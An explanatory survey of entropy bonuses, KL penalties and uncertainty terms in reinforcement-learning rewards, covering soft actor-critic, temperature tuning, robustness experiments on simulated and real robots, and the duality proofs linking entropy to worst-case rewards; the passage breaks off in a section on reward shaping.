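# Entropy and Uncertainty in Reward Functions for Robust Reinforcement Learning

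## Reward, entropy, uncertainty and robustness

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward rarely represents perfectly what the designers want done, and the environment where the agent is used rarely matches its training environment exactly, so an agent that did very well in training can do badly afterwards. One family of remedies adds a term to the reward that depends on how uncertain something is, such as the agent's next action, the state it will reach, or a model's prediction about the world.

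### The parts of the problem

A robot arm pushing a puck across a table to a goal illustrates the basic terms. The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next, here the positions of the arm and the puck and how fast they are moving. An action is the arm's movement over the next fraction of a second. The dynamics give the probability of each next state for each current state and action; a given push might usually send the puck 10 cm, but sometimes 9 or 11 cm. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, usually a probability distribution over actions in each state. The reward is a number the agent receives after every step, such as −1 while the puck is away from the goal and 0 once it gets there. This setup is called a Markov decision process, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action.

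The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Discounting is also equivalent to ending the run with probability 1 − γ at every step, as Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*.

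Standard reinforcement learning maximises only the expected return. If the agent sees the full state, at least one of the best policies is deterministic, which means it always takes the same action in the same state. Once the agent has found a best route to the goal, the objective gives it no reason to learn another. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, showed why this matters with a puck-pushing task. They trained two policies on an empty table and then placed a barrier on it. The deterministic policy from standard training almost always ran into the barrier. The other policy, trained with a bonus for varied actions, used many routes and often went round it.

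### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a distribution p over a finite set of actions it is

H(p) = −Σ p(a) log p(a),

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose the arm can push in four directions. If it picks each with probability 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.386 nats, the most that four options allow. If it picks one direction with probability 0.97 and the others with 0.01 each, the favourite contributes 0.030 and the other three 0.046 apiece, 0.168 nats in all. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of options: 4 in the first case, about 1.2 in the second.

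Real robots choose actions from a continuous range, where entropy is an integral over a probability density instead of a sum. A density can exceed 1, so the entropy can be negative. A uniform choice over a range of width w has entropy log w, so a push chosen uniformly between −1 and 1 has entropy log 2, about 0.69, and one chosen uniformly between −0.25 and 0.25 has entropy log 0.5, about −0.69. Entropy also depends on the units. If the first range is in metres, the same behaviour in centimetres has entropy log 200, about 5.30. Changing the units shifts every policy's entropy by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons between policies, but it can change the sign of the entropy bonus, which matters in tasks that can end early.

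KL divergence, or relative entropy, measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) ).

It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, and a change of units leaves it alone. The lopsided distribution above has a KL divergence of about 1.22 from the uniform one, which is just 1.386 minus 0.168. For a finite set of actions, then, a bonus for entropy and a charge for departing from uniform behaviour are the same thing up to a constant. (The measure is not symmetric. Swap p and q and the answer is 2.08.)

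Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, gives a small example of the effect of a KL penalty. An agent may bias a fair coin, but it incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence from the fair coin, plus a penalty of 1 if the coin lands heads. Leaving the coin fair gives an average total penalty of 0.5. Forcing tails every time is worse, at log 2, or about 0.69. The best choice is to let heads come up 27% of the time, which gives an average total of 0.38. Penalties and bonuses of this kind generally produce agents that favour the better option but still sometimes choose the other.

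### Not knowing, and luck

Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. If the friction of the table is unknown, for example, a few dozen pushes would be enough to measure it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcomes themselves. If the motor jitters, identical commands give slightly different pushes, and even a million pushes would only reveal the size of the jitter, not remove it.

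The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty with neural networks is to train an ensemble of models on the same task from different random starting points, often on different random samples of the data. The spread of their predictions is the estimate. It is small where data are plentiful and tends to grow where data are scarce, because there the data don't determine the answer and each model extrapolates differently. For example, five models predicting how far a familiar push will move the puck might give 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 cm, a standard deviation of 0.14 cm. For a push much harder than any in the data, they might give 4, 9, 10, 12 and 15 cm, which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.6 cm. If each model also predicts how noisy the outcome will be, the average of those noise levels estimates the aleatoric uncertainty.

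The models in an ensemble usually share a design and most of their data, so they can all make the same mistake. The spread of their predictions is then small even though the answer is wrong. Agreement is therefore decent evidence that the data determined an answer, but weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### What "robust" means

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual technical definition of robustness: the designer does not know the dynamics P or the reward function r exactly, only that they lie in some uncertainty set U, and looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance over U.

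maximise over policies π: the minimum, over all (P, r) in U, of the expected return of π

In effect, an adversary sees the policy and then picks the member of U that hurts it most. The size of U limits what the adversary can do. The guarantee covers only the members of U, but a larger set is not automatically better. If the adversary can put barriers anywhere on the table, the policy with the best worst case may be not to push at all.

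The robust objective can favour a different policy from the one with the highest average reward. Suppose one of ten possible tables has a barrier across the short route. Policy A takes the short route and earns 10 on nine tables and 0 on the tenth. Policy B takes a detour and earns 7 on all of them. Domain randomisation, which trains an agent across many randomly varied simulations to maximise its average reward, favours A, which averages 9 to B's 7. The robust objective favours B because its worst-case reward is 7, while A's is 0.

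Robustness also differs from risk aversion. Suppose the robot faces a single table, known in every detail, but its motor slips in one run out of ten. Policy A now earns 10 in nine runs out of ten and 0 in the other, while policy B still earns 7. A risk-averse designer might judge both by conditional value at risk, here the average return over the worst tenth of runs, and would then choose B. The returns are the same as in the earlier example, but there a little exploration would reveal which of the ten tables the robot is facing, whereas no amount of exploration stops the motor from slipping. Ashlag and colleagues make the same distinction, with robust reinforcement learning addressing epistemic uncertainty about the dynamics and the reward, and risk-averse reinforcement learning addressing aleatoric uncertainty.

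### Ways to put uncertainty into the reward

Solving the robust objective directly typically requires training or computing an adversary alongside the agent. Adding a term to the reward takes much less computation.

The most common such term is a bonus for varied behaviour. An action entropy bonus replaces the reward r(s, a) with r(s, a) + α H(π(·|s)), where H(π(·|s)) is the entropy of the policy's action distribution in the current state and α, the temperature, sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. Reinforcement learning with this objective is called maximum-entropy RL. A state entropy bonus instead adds α times the entropy of the distribution of states that the agent visits over the long run. A policy can have high action entropy but low state entropy, as when a robot arm trembles while following the same route every time.

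Another approach uses the opposite sign and rewards predictability, for example by subtracting an amount that grows as the probability a model assigned to the next state falls. The reward can also penalize uncertainty directly, as in r(s, a) − λ u(s, a), where u estimates epistemic uncertainty, for example from the spread of an ensemble, and λ is a weight.

People recommend both more and less entropy for robustness because they have different problems in mind. The variety that comes with more entropy should help if the change blocks some ways of doing the task and leaves others open, while the predictability that comes with less should help if the change breaks behaviour that depends on fine, constant correction. The uncertainty penalty should help if the agent's model is unreliable in places, because an agent that maximises reward under a faulty model will tend to exploit errors that overestimate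 the reward. A theorem also shows that the action-entropy bonus is equivalent to training against a worst-case reward.

### A term in the reward and a term in the loss

Entropy can be added to the reward or to the policy loss, and descriptions of "entropy regularisation" often don't distinguish the two. Many algorithms alternate between estimating how much future reward each action leads to and adjusting the policy towards actions with high estimates. Entropy added to the reward becomes part of these estimates, so entropy in later states affects the estimates for earlier actions, and therefore where the agent goes. Entropy added to the loss enters only when the policy is adjusted. It keeps the action distribution in the current state from collapsing, but doesn't directly affect which states are worth reaching.

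The soft value of a state, which is the expected future task reward plus entropy bonuses from there onward, makes the difference concrete. If Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards, then

V(s) = α log Σ exp( Q(s, a) / α ).

With α = 1, a spot on the table with two routes to the goal, each worth 10, has a soft value of 10 + log 2, or about 10.69. A spot with a single route worth 10.5 has a soft value of 10.5. With entropy only in the loss, the estimates are 10 and 10.5, so the agent favours the spot with one route. With entropy in the reward, it heads for the spot with two routes and gives up half a point of task reward. Todorov noticed the same effect in his own framework and described it as a preference for error tolerance.

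The formula can overvalue gambles when the dynamics are random. Levine shows that deriving it by asking which actions are probable given that everything turned out well makes the agent act as if it could control chance. A gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise is worth 1 on average, but the formula derived this way values it at 7.7. The standard version of maximum-entropy RL avoids this by taking an ordinary average over next states.

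Adding an entropy term to the reward can change whether an agent benefits from prolonging a run or ending it. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) show this in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* with a chain of five positions, where every step gives a reward of −0.05 and the run ends when the agent reaches the far end. Actions lie between −1 and 1, so a uniformly random policy has entropy 0.69, which earns a bonus of 0.14 per step at a temperature of 0.2. The net reward is therefore about +0.09 per step, and the agent earns more by never finishing. If the actions ranged from −0.25 to 0.25, the entropy term would instead be a penalty of 0.14 per step, giving the agent a reason to end the run as early as possible, even in a task where the goal is to stay alive.

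Yu and colleagues then trained soft actor-critic, a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, on the chain. With a fixed temperature, the standard algorithm made hardly any progress, while a version with entropy only in the loss and one that subtracted the running average of the bonus both did well. With an automatically adjusted temperature, the standard algorithm reached a perfect success rate, but later than the other two. All three found the best behaviour in a variant of the chain that never ends, as expected if the problem was the choice of when to stop. The problem also appeared in a less artificial task, a simulated two-legged walker. At one stage of training, the robot did the splits and stayed there, collecting entropy bonuses until time ran out.

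Across a larger set of control tasks, entropy in the loss alone gave performance and robustness comparable to or better than entropy in both the loss and the reward. Yu and colleagues do not claim that the reward term is unnecessary. Still, the theorem about worst-case rewards concerns the reward term, so if the loss term alone gives similar robustness, the theorem may not be the main reason these agents are robust. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) further weakens the link between entropy and good training. It includes a test on Atari games with entropy switched off in both the loss and the reward. The paper's alternative algorithms held their scores after 10 million steps, but the discrete form of soft actor-critic did not. The test measured scores only in the games as trained, not robustness to changes in the environment.

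### Where the idea came from

The mathematics is older than its use for robustness. *Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) traces one line of it to work on quantum mechanics that began in the 1960s. Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* (2005) described a class of control problems in which physical noise plays the role of temperature, and Todorov's KL cost belongs to the same family. The name "maximum entropy" has a different origin. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to infer what 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers valued in a road from the routes they drove. Many reward functions and policies fit the same routes, so the researchers chose the distribution over routes that matched the data and was otherwise as spread out as possible. In *Modeling Interaction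 via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) extended this to random dynamics, where an agent cannot know the next state before it acts, and derived the soft value recursion. They also proved that, for someone predicting the agent's actions, the maximum-entropy prediction has the smallest worst-case log loss, which penalizes giving low probability to what then happens. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) gave what they describe as the first proof that the entropy bonus protects the agent itself against changed dynamics.

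## A bonus for varied actions in robot control

Soft actor-critic is the best-known algorithm that gives an agent an entropy bonus, a reward for varied actions. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) wanted a method that could train real robots, on which every trial takes time and can damage the hardware. Earlier methods needed too many trials, and a slightly wrong setting could ruin the result. The researchers added the entropy bonus mainly to improve exploration and stabilise training, but also expected it to make policies more robust.

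The objective, as in maximum-entropy RL, is the discounted sum over a run of the task reward plus α times the action entropy. As α approaches zero, this becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

### How soft actor-critic learns

The actor is the policy. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates how much task reward and later entropy bonus will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. Learning alternates between improving the critic and the actor.

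The critic's update, the soft Bellman backup, replaces the current estimate with the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state s′:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s′) = E[ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

The average of −log π(a′|s′) over the policy's choices of a′ is the policy's entropy at s′. Q(s, a) doesn't include an entropy bonus for s itself, because the action there is already fixed as a. V(s) includes that bonus, and the backup adds it to the estimates for actions taken in earlier states.

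Suppose a puck has reached a spot where three pushes are possible, with Q-values of 10, 9 and 5. Let α be 1, and let the policy pick the pushes with probabilities of 72.7%, 26.8% and 0.5%. The average Q-value is 9.71 and the entropy is 0.61 nats, so the soft value of the spot is 10.32. If the push that leads there has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, its Q-value becomes 9.21. Without the entropy, it would be 8.61. Repeating the backup passes such differences to earlier and earlier pushes.

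The actor's update moves the policy towards a distribution proportional to exp(Q/α):

π_new(·|s) = the π′ in Π that minimises KL( π′(·|s) ‖ exp(Q(s, ·)/α) / Z(s) )

Π is the set of policies the designer allows, for example all Gaussian distributions, and Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The three percentages above come from this formula with no restriction on the policy. Each time an action's Q-value falls by α, its probability shrinks by a factor of e, about 2.7. With α = 0.1, the best push would get more than 99.9% of the probability, and with α = 5, the split would be about 46%, 37% and 17%. The temperature therefore sets how large a difference in value has to be to affect the probabilities much.

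Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating the two steps converges to the best policy in Π when there are finitely many actions and the calculations are exact. A robot has a continuous range of actions and far too many states for a table, so neural networks represent both Q and the policy, and the proof no longer applies. The algorithm stores past experience, draws random batches from it, and updates each network slightly in turn. Reusing old experience is a large part of why it needs fewer trials. The backup uses a slowly changing copy of the Q network to keep Q stable.

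The usual Gaussian policy also limits how actions can vary. If pushing left and pushing right both work but pushing straight ahead doesn't, exp(Q/α) has two peaks, but a Gaussian has only one. The many routes that trained policies take probably come mostly from small variations that add up over many steps, rather than from a choice between left and right at a single step.

### Tuning the temperature

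Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but in maximum-entropy RL it has the same effect as dividing the temperature α by 10. A temperature that suits one task can therefore be badly wrong for another, and it can become wrong within a single task as the robot improves and collects more reward.

Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the fixed temperature with a target for the entropy. The designer asks for the highest task reward subject to an average entropy of at least H̄. The standard way to solve a constrained problem like this is to add the constraint to the objective with a price attached, called a Lagrange multiplier:

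r(s, a) + α ( H(π(·|s)) − H̄ )

For a fixed α, the part with H̄ is a constant, so the best policy is the same as under the original objective. The temperature is thus the price of entropy, and the algorithm can adjust it during training:

α ← α − η × ( average entropy − H̄ )

where η is a small step size. If the policy has become too predictable, α rises and entropy becomes more valuable; if the policy is more random than required, α falls. The algorithm takes one small step on α at a time instead of solving the problem fully, which gives up any guarantee of reaching the optimum, though it worked well in the experiments.

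The entropy constraint applies to the average over the states the agent visits, not to each state separately. A walking robot can therefore move precisely when a misplaced foot would tip it over, and vary its movements when precision matters less.

*Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) notes that the usual entropy target is minus the number of action dimensions. For an arm with seven joints, the target would be −7 nats, or −1 per joint. A uniform distribution with an entropy of −1 has a width of 0.37, which is a little under a fifth of the range if each action runs from −1 to 1. The rule only makes sense because programmers normally scale actions to about that range.

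Automatic temperature tuning is now the normal way to run soft actor-critic, according to Bista's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. It solves a training problem but doesn't directly address robustness. The procedure searches for the lowest temperature that keeps entropy at a target, and the usual target is chosen because policies learn well with it. Someone who wants a policy to withstand disturbances may need to set a higher target.

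### A robot that learned to walk

Early evidence from hardware comes from Minitaur, a small four-legged robot that Haarnoja and colleagues trained to walk without a simulation or a model of the robot. An on-board computer ran the latest policy, a motion-capture system measured the robot's position to compute the reward, and a workstation updated the networks from the stored experience. A person had to step in when the robot fell over or ran out of room. The robot learned a stable gait in about two hours, after about 400 trials, or 160,000 control steps.

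The researchers trained the policy only on flat ground, then tested it on a slope, on an obstacle made of wooden blocks and on steps. It handled all three, and they describe it as "moderately robust".

This result was impressive for 2018, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy bonus. Some of the gait's sturdiness may have come from learning on real hardware, where a robot has to deal with slipping feet and imperfect motors with or without the bonus. Later work also made the bonus look less essential to the speed of learning. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a four-legged robot in 20 minutes, and credited the speed to recent algorithms and software combined with a carefully tuned controller. They trained it directly on flat ground, grass, mulch and a hiking trail, so the experiments didn't test its gaits on unseen terrain.

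### Disturbances in simulation

Simulation makes it easier to change the entropy bonus while keeping the rest of the training the same. In the puck-pushing test with a barrier, Eysenbach and Levine used identical code for both policies but set the temperature to 0.01 for one and 0.00001 for the other. The barrier was three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly halfway between the puck's starting point and the goal. They ran each policy for 100 episodes. Because only the temperature differed, the bonus probably explains why the higher-temperature policy often got round the barrier and the other almost never did. The test can't separate the effect of entropy in the reward from that of entropy in the loss, since a tiny temperature removes both. Yu and colleagues found that the loss term alone gave similar robustness in their tasks.

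In a second test, a simulated arm had to press a button, and the experimenters shifted the button's position in the policy's observations. The high-entropy policy had learned to press the button from many arm poses, some of which still worked after the shift. The policy from standard training always used the same pose and failed when that pose missed the button.

Barriers and shifted buttons stay in place for the whole episode. To test a sudden disturbance, Eysenbach and Levine moved the puck after 20 steps, in a random direction and by a varying distance, and averaged the reward over 100 runs for each distance. They compared policies trained at several temperatures. All of them did well when nobody moved the puck, but only the one with the highest temperature withstood the larger shifts. Without a disturbance, a policy trained with a small entropy bonus can therefore look as good as one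 trained with a large bonus.

The peg-insertion test comes closest to a true worst case because its disturbances were deliberately chosen, which makes them harder to survive than random ones. A simulated arm had to put a peg into a hole, and for each trained policy a search algorithm looked for the shift of the hole that was worst for that policy. With small shifts, both the standard policy and the high-entropy policy succeeded almost every time. At 1.5 cm and 2 cm only the high-entropy policy still succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The standard policy always took the same route to the hole, while the high-entropy policy took many. Varied routes help as long as some of them still end near the hole.

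These comparisons were with ordinary reinforcement learning, which isn't designed to be robust. Eysenbach and Levine also ran a harder comparison, against PR-MDP and NR-MDP, two robust methods that train an adversary alongside the agent to interfere with its actions. They used three simulated walking and running robots whose masses changed between training and evaluation. They trained each method 5 times from different random starting points and evaluated each trained policy over 30 episodes. Soft actor-critic with a large temperature did about as well as the two adversarial methods, and sometimes better.

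Soft actor-critic may have done better simply because it is a newer algorithm than the one underneath PR-MDP and NR-MDP. To test this, the experimenters gave the older methods larger networks, a second critic and more exploration, one change at a time. None of these changes helped much overall, though PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method on one robot, the one-legged Hopper, at high masses. These tests upgraded parts of the old algorithm rather than rebuilding the methods on the new one, so the newer algorithm could still explain some of the difference. The comparison between small and large temperatures is more convincing because the algorithm stays the same.

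The temperature needed depends on the task. The barrier test used 0.01 and the button test used 10, but either number means little without the scale of the rewards. In every case, though, robustness depended on giving entropy a substantial weight, so training with soft actor-critic is not enough by itself to make a policy robust.

To test robustness to altered rewards, Eysenbach and Levine trained policies on four standard control tasks and scored them under the worst reward function from the set that their theorem describes. That worst reward is r(s, a) − log π(a|s), and its average is the task reward plus the policy's entropy. Maximum-entropy training maximises nearly the same quantity, so it is unsurprising that it scored well and standard training did not. The experiment confirms that the algorithm can optimise its objective on these tasks, but it is weak evidence of robustness to the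 reward errors a designer is likely to make.

The researchers also tried to protect an agent against reward functions chosen in advance. They used 10 small problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions, and looked for a policy whose worst result across the five functions was as good as possible. To find it, they searched for a substitute reward pessimistic enough to cover all five, then applied maximum-entropy RL to that substitute. On a scale where 1 is the best possible worst case, this method averaged 0.91. Choosing actions uniformly at random scored 0.60, and optimising the lowest of the five rewards for each action scored 0.56. The entropy bonus worked well here, but only after the researchers had computed a suitable reward.

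### Why fixed noise is not enough

A simpler way to get varied behaviour is to train a deterministic policy and add random noise to its actions. This can protect against some disturbances, but the amount of noise is the same everywhere, including where a small mistake has serious consequences.

Eysenbach and Levine compared a maximum-entropy policy with a deterministic one on a task where an agent had to cross a two-dimensional map from the top left to the bottom right in 48 steps. Regions near the start carried a penalty of 10 per step. The maximum-entropy policy moved precisely past these regions, then varied its path over the open ground in the second half of the run. They then added an L-shaped obstacle that was absent during training. The maximum-entropy policy often found its way round it, while the deterministic policy always hit it. With enough Gaussian noise added, the deterministic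 policy could also get round the obstacle, but the same noise sent it into the penalty regions.

The exp(Q/α) term makes the policy's randomness depend on how much Q-values differ between actions. The action distribution is narrow next to a penalty region, where good and bad actions have very different Q-values, and wide in the open, where many directions have nearly the same value. The backup also accounts for the policy's randomness when it computes these Q-values. If a narrow gap is dangerous for an agent whose movements vary, the states leading to it lose value, and the agent can learn a route that stays further away, which it could not do if the noise were added only after training.

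### Noisy observations

A robot can also fail because its sensors are wrong, even when the world around it hasn't changed. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem in two chaotic systems, where small errors grow quickly. They used the Lorenz system, three equations that were originally a simplified model of atmospheric convection, and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts, among other things. In each, the agent had to control the system while keeping a penalty low.

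The researchers used PPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm, and trained ten policies per system at each of five entropy coefficients. The coefficient fell steadily from its initial value to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies pursued the same objective for the rest. The observations had no noise during training. Afterwards, the researchers added random noise at three strengths and measured the fraction by which the cost increased.

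Some entropy early in training made the policies more robust in both systems. Robustness kept improving up to the largest entropy coefficient in the Lorenz system, but in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system it got worse beyond a threshold. More entropy is therefore not always better, even with one algorithm and one kind of disturbance, and nobody could have predicted the threshold from the Lorenz results.

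The schedule removed the bonus long before training ended, so the bonus's lasting effect must have come from how the early phase shaped the networks. The size of the network weights, which limits how sharply a policy's output can change when its input changes, followed the same pattern as the robustness. In the Lorenz system the weights tended to shrink as the coefficient rose, and in the other system they shrank and then grew again past the threshold. The less robust policies also tended to have action probabilities that were more sensitive to the weights. These are correlations across five coefficients, but they suggest that early randomness produced smoother policies, which react less to small input errors. In the puck-pushing tests, by contrast, a policy survived because it had learned several routes.

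If smoothness is the goal, the training objective can include it directly. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build on a method that penalises the KL divergence between the policy's action distribution for the true observation and its distribution for the most damaging observation within a small distance. The policy can still act predictably, as long as a small sensor error does not change its action distribution much. The weight of the penalty, like the temperature, is hard to choose, and they tune it in much the same way. The designer sets the largest tolerable loss of reward under attack, and the weight rises while the estimated loss is above that limit and falls while it is below.

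They tested this on three simulated robots, with 2,328 differently configured attackers for each method on each robot. On a two-legged walker, the worst average return over three families of attack was 3,866 with automatic tuning and 401 with a fixed weight. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it was 4,802 with automatic tuning and 3,796 with a fixed weight. On Hopper, the fixed weight did slightly better, with 1,129 against 1,074. Automatic tuning still requires choosing a tolerance, and the best one in these tests was 10% for the walker, 20% for Hopper and 50% for HalfCheetah. None of the eight methods Andam and colleagues compared relies on a large entropy bonus, so it remains open whether a high temperature would protect a robot equally well against deliberately corrupted observations.

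## What the action bonus provably protects against

A proof can cover a whole uncertainty set, while simulations test only the disturbances that somebody thought to try. The proof is exact for errors in the reward, where the policy that maximises reward plus action entropy also has the best worst-case performance over a particular set of altered rewards. There is only a loose lower bound for changed dynamics, such as barriers and heavier robots, and a 2025 theorem rules out an exact result.

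### Why entropy equals a worst case

Take a single state with A possible actions, so that a policy π is just a list of A probabilities. The designer wrote down the reward r, but the true reward is r′. Call r(a) − r′(a) the cut to action a, which is negative if the true reward is higher than the designer thought. The adversary may choose any r′ that satisfies

α log Σ exp( (r(a) − r′(a)) / α ) ≤ α log A + ε

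where ε ≥ 0 is the adversary's budget. The left-hand side is called a log-sum-exp, and it acts as a smooth stand-in for the largest cut. With no cuts at all it equals α log A, so the set always contains r itself.

The proof needs one inequality. For any numbers x(a) and any policy π,

Σ π(a) x(a) + H(π) ≤ log Σ exp( x(a) ).

The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence of π from the distribution proportional to exp(x). It is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions match. (In the language of convex duality, log-sum-exp and negative entropy are conjugates of each other.) Now let x be the cuts divided by α, multiply through by α, and replace the log-sum-exp with its upper limit:

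E[r′] ≥ E[r] + α H(π) − α log A − ε

where the averages are over the policy's actions. The adversary reaches this bound by matching the cuts to the policy:

r′(a) = r(a) − α log π(a) − α log A − ε.

The last two terms of the bound are the same for every policy. Maximising the other two, the expected reward and the entropy bonus, therefore gives the policy with the best worst case.

### A machine with two arms

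Suppose a slot machine has two arms with rewards 2 and 1, and let α = 1 and ε = 0. The condition on the adversary becomes

exp(cut to arm 1) + exp(cut to arm 2) ≤ 2.

Leaving both rewards alone uses up the whole allowance, since 1 + 1 = 2. The adversary can therefore lower one arm's reward only by raising the other's.

| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.31 |
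| Arm 1 with probability 0.73, arm 2 with 0.27 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Each arm with probability 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 1.50 |

An agent that always pulls arm 1 gains nothing when the adversary raises the reward of arm 2. The adversary can therefore raise that reward without limit and cut the reward of arm 1 by almost log 2, or about 0.69.

The probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 are proportional to exp(2) and exp(1), so this is the maximum-entropy RL policy. The worst reward against it lowers arm 1 by 0.38 and raises arm 2 by 0.62, so both arms are worth 1.62. Every policy earns 1.62 under that reward, so no policy can have a worst case above 1.62. Compared with always pulling arm 1, the maximum-entropy policy has an expected reward 0.27 lower and a worst case 0.31 higher.

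The even split is safe from this adversary, which can't gain by moving reward between two arms that the agent pulls equally often. But the even split loses too much reward by pulling the worse arm half the time. In general, the adversary lowers the reward for actions that the policy chooses more often than an even split would, and raises it for the rest.

### Which mistakes the set contains

The bonus determines the uncertainty set, so the designer doesn't choose it, and it may not match the mistakes a designer is likely to make. Suppose arm 1 is really worth 1.5 and the reward for arm 2 is correct. This error seems mild and plausible, but the set with ε = 0 excludes it because exp(0.5) + 1 is 2.65, which is more than 2. Raising the budget ε to 0.28 is enough to include it. This lowers every policy's worst case by 0.28, so the best policy stays the same. At the same temperature, a designer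 who fears large errors therefore gets the same policy as one who fears small errors, but with a weaker guarantee.

The temperature α changes the policy because it changes the shape of the set. As α approaches zero, the condition becomes a cap of ε on the cut to any single action's reward. As α grows, it approaches a cap of ε on the average cut across the actions. The adversary can then take 100 from one arm as long as it adds 100 to the other, so the only safe response is to pull both equally. Ashlag and colleagues prove these limiting cases for the state entropy bonus and note that the action bonus appears to behave the same way.

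Over many steps, the condition applies to the average over the states that the policy visits, so the adversary can make big changes in a few states and none elsewhere. Because different policies visit different states, each policy is also evaluated against its own set of reward errors, whereas the usual robust objective uses one common set for all policies. This makes no difference with a single state, but in longer tasks "the best worst case" compares policies evaluated against somewhat different sets of errors.

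### How the result developed

Maximum-entropy algorithms worked well, but nobody had a basic argument for why anyone should maximise their objective instead of expected reward. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) took up this problem in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, which describes a game where one player picks the policy and the other picks the reward function. The intuition comes from rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat, unlike one who mixes moves.

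The same paper contains a result about unknown goals that doesn't involve an adversary. A cookie is in one of two jars, and the agent keeps choosing a jar until it finds the cookie. If it chooses the correct jar with probability π on each try, it needs 1/π tries on average. The expected number of tries is lowest when the agent chooses each jar with probability proportional to the square root of its belief that the cookie is there. With beliefs of 80% and 20%, these probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent needs 1.8 tries on average. Choosing according to the beliefs themselves takes 2 tries on average, and an agent that always chooses the likelier jar never finds the cookie if it is in the other one. Maximum-entropy RL finds the best policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the agent's belief.

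This result depends on the agent having no memory between tries. An agent that remembered which jar it had found empty would look in the likelier jar first and then in the other, for an average of 1.2 tries. The result also gives no method for finding a suitable reward in a larger problem, as Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge. It does show that randomness can make up for missing memory when the goal is unknown.

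The later paper by Eysenbach and Levine, with the puck-pushing simulations, gives the theorem about altered rewards for multi-step tasks. The theorem requires finite rewards and a policy that gives every action some probability. Its equation omits the constants, which doesn't affect the choice of policy but does affect which rewards are in the set. With a finite number of actions, the worst case in the equation is the expected reward plus the entropy. For any policy with some randomness, this is higher than the expected reward under the original reward r, so r can't be in the set. Ashlag and colleagues solve this problem by including the temperature, the budget and the log A term.

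*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) uses the same kind of duality to extend the result from entropy to a general class of penalties on the policy. In each case, the policy that is best with the penalty is also best for some worst-case reward. Changing the penalty changes how the adversary is penalized for altering the reward. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) works in the other direction, starting from a set of possible rewards and deriving the penalty that gives the same answer. Policy iteration, a standard method that alternates between evaluating and improving a policy, then converges as fast on the robust problem as on an ordinary one.

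Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the sets for KL divergence from a reference policy, and for a wider family called alpha-divergences. With a KL penalty, the adversary's condition weighs each action by how often the reference policy takes it:

α log Σ π_ref(a) exp( (r(a) − r′(a)) / α ) ≤ ε

With a uniform reference policy, the KL penalty reduces to the entropy case. In the two-armed example with α = 1 and ε = 0, the reward for arm 1 can be cut by at most 0.11 if the reference policy pulls that arm 90% of the time, and by up to 2.30 if it pulls it only 10% of the time. A KL penalty therefore protects well against overrated actions that the reference policy rarely takes, but hardly at all against errors in the actions it takes often. This tradeoff is reasonable if the reference policy comes from experience that the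 designer trusts.

### Rewards that differ without changing the ranking

A more recent objection is that these sets contain a great many rewards that are different as numbers but equivalent as instructions. Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build it on potential-based shaping, an old technique for making rewards easier to learn from. The designer picks any function Φ of the state and adds

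γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. Over a whole run, all these terms cancel except −Φ at the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

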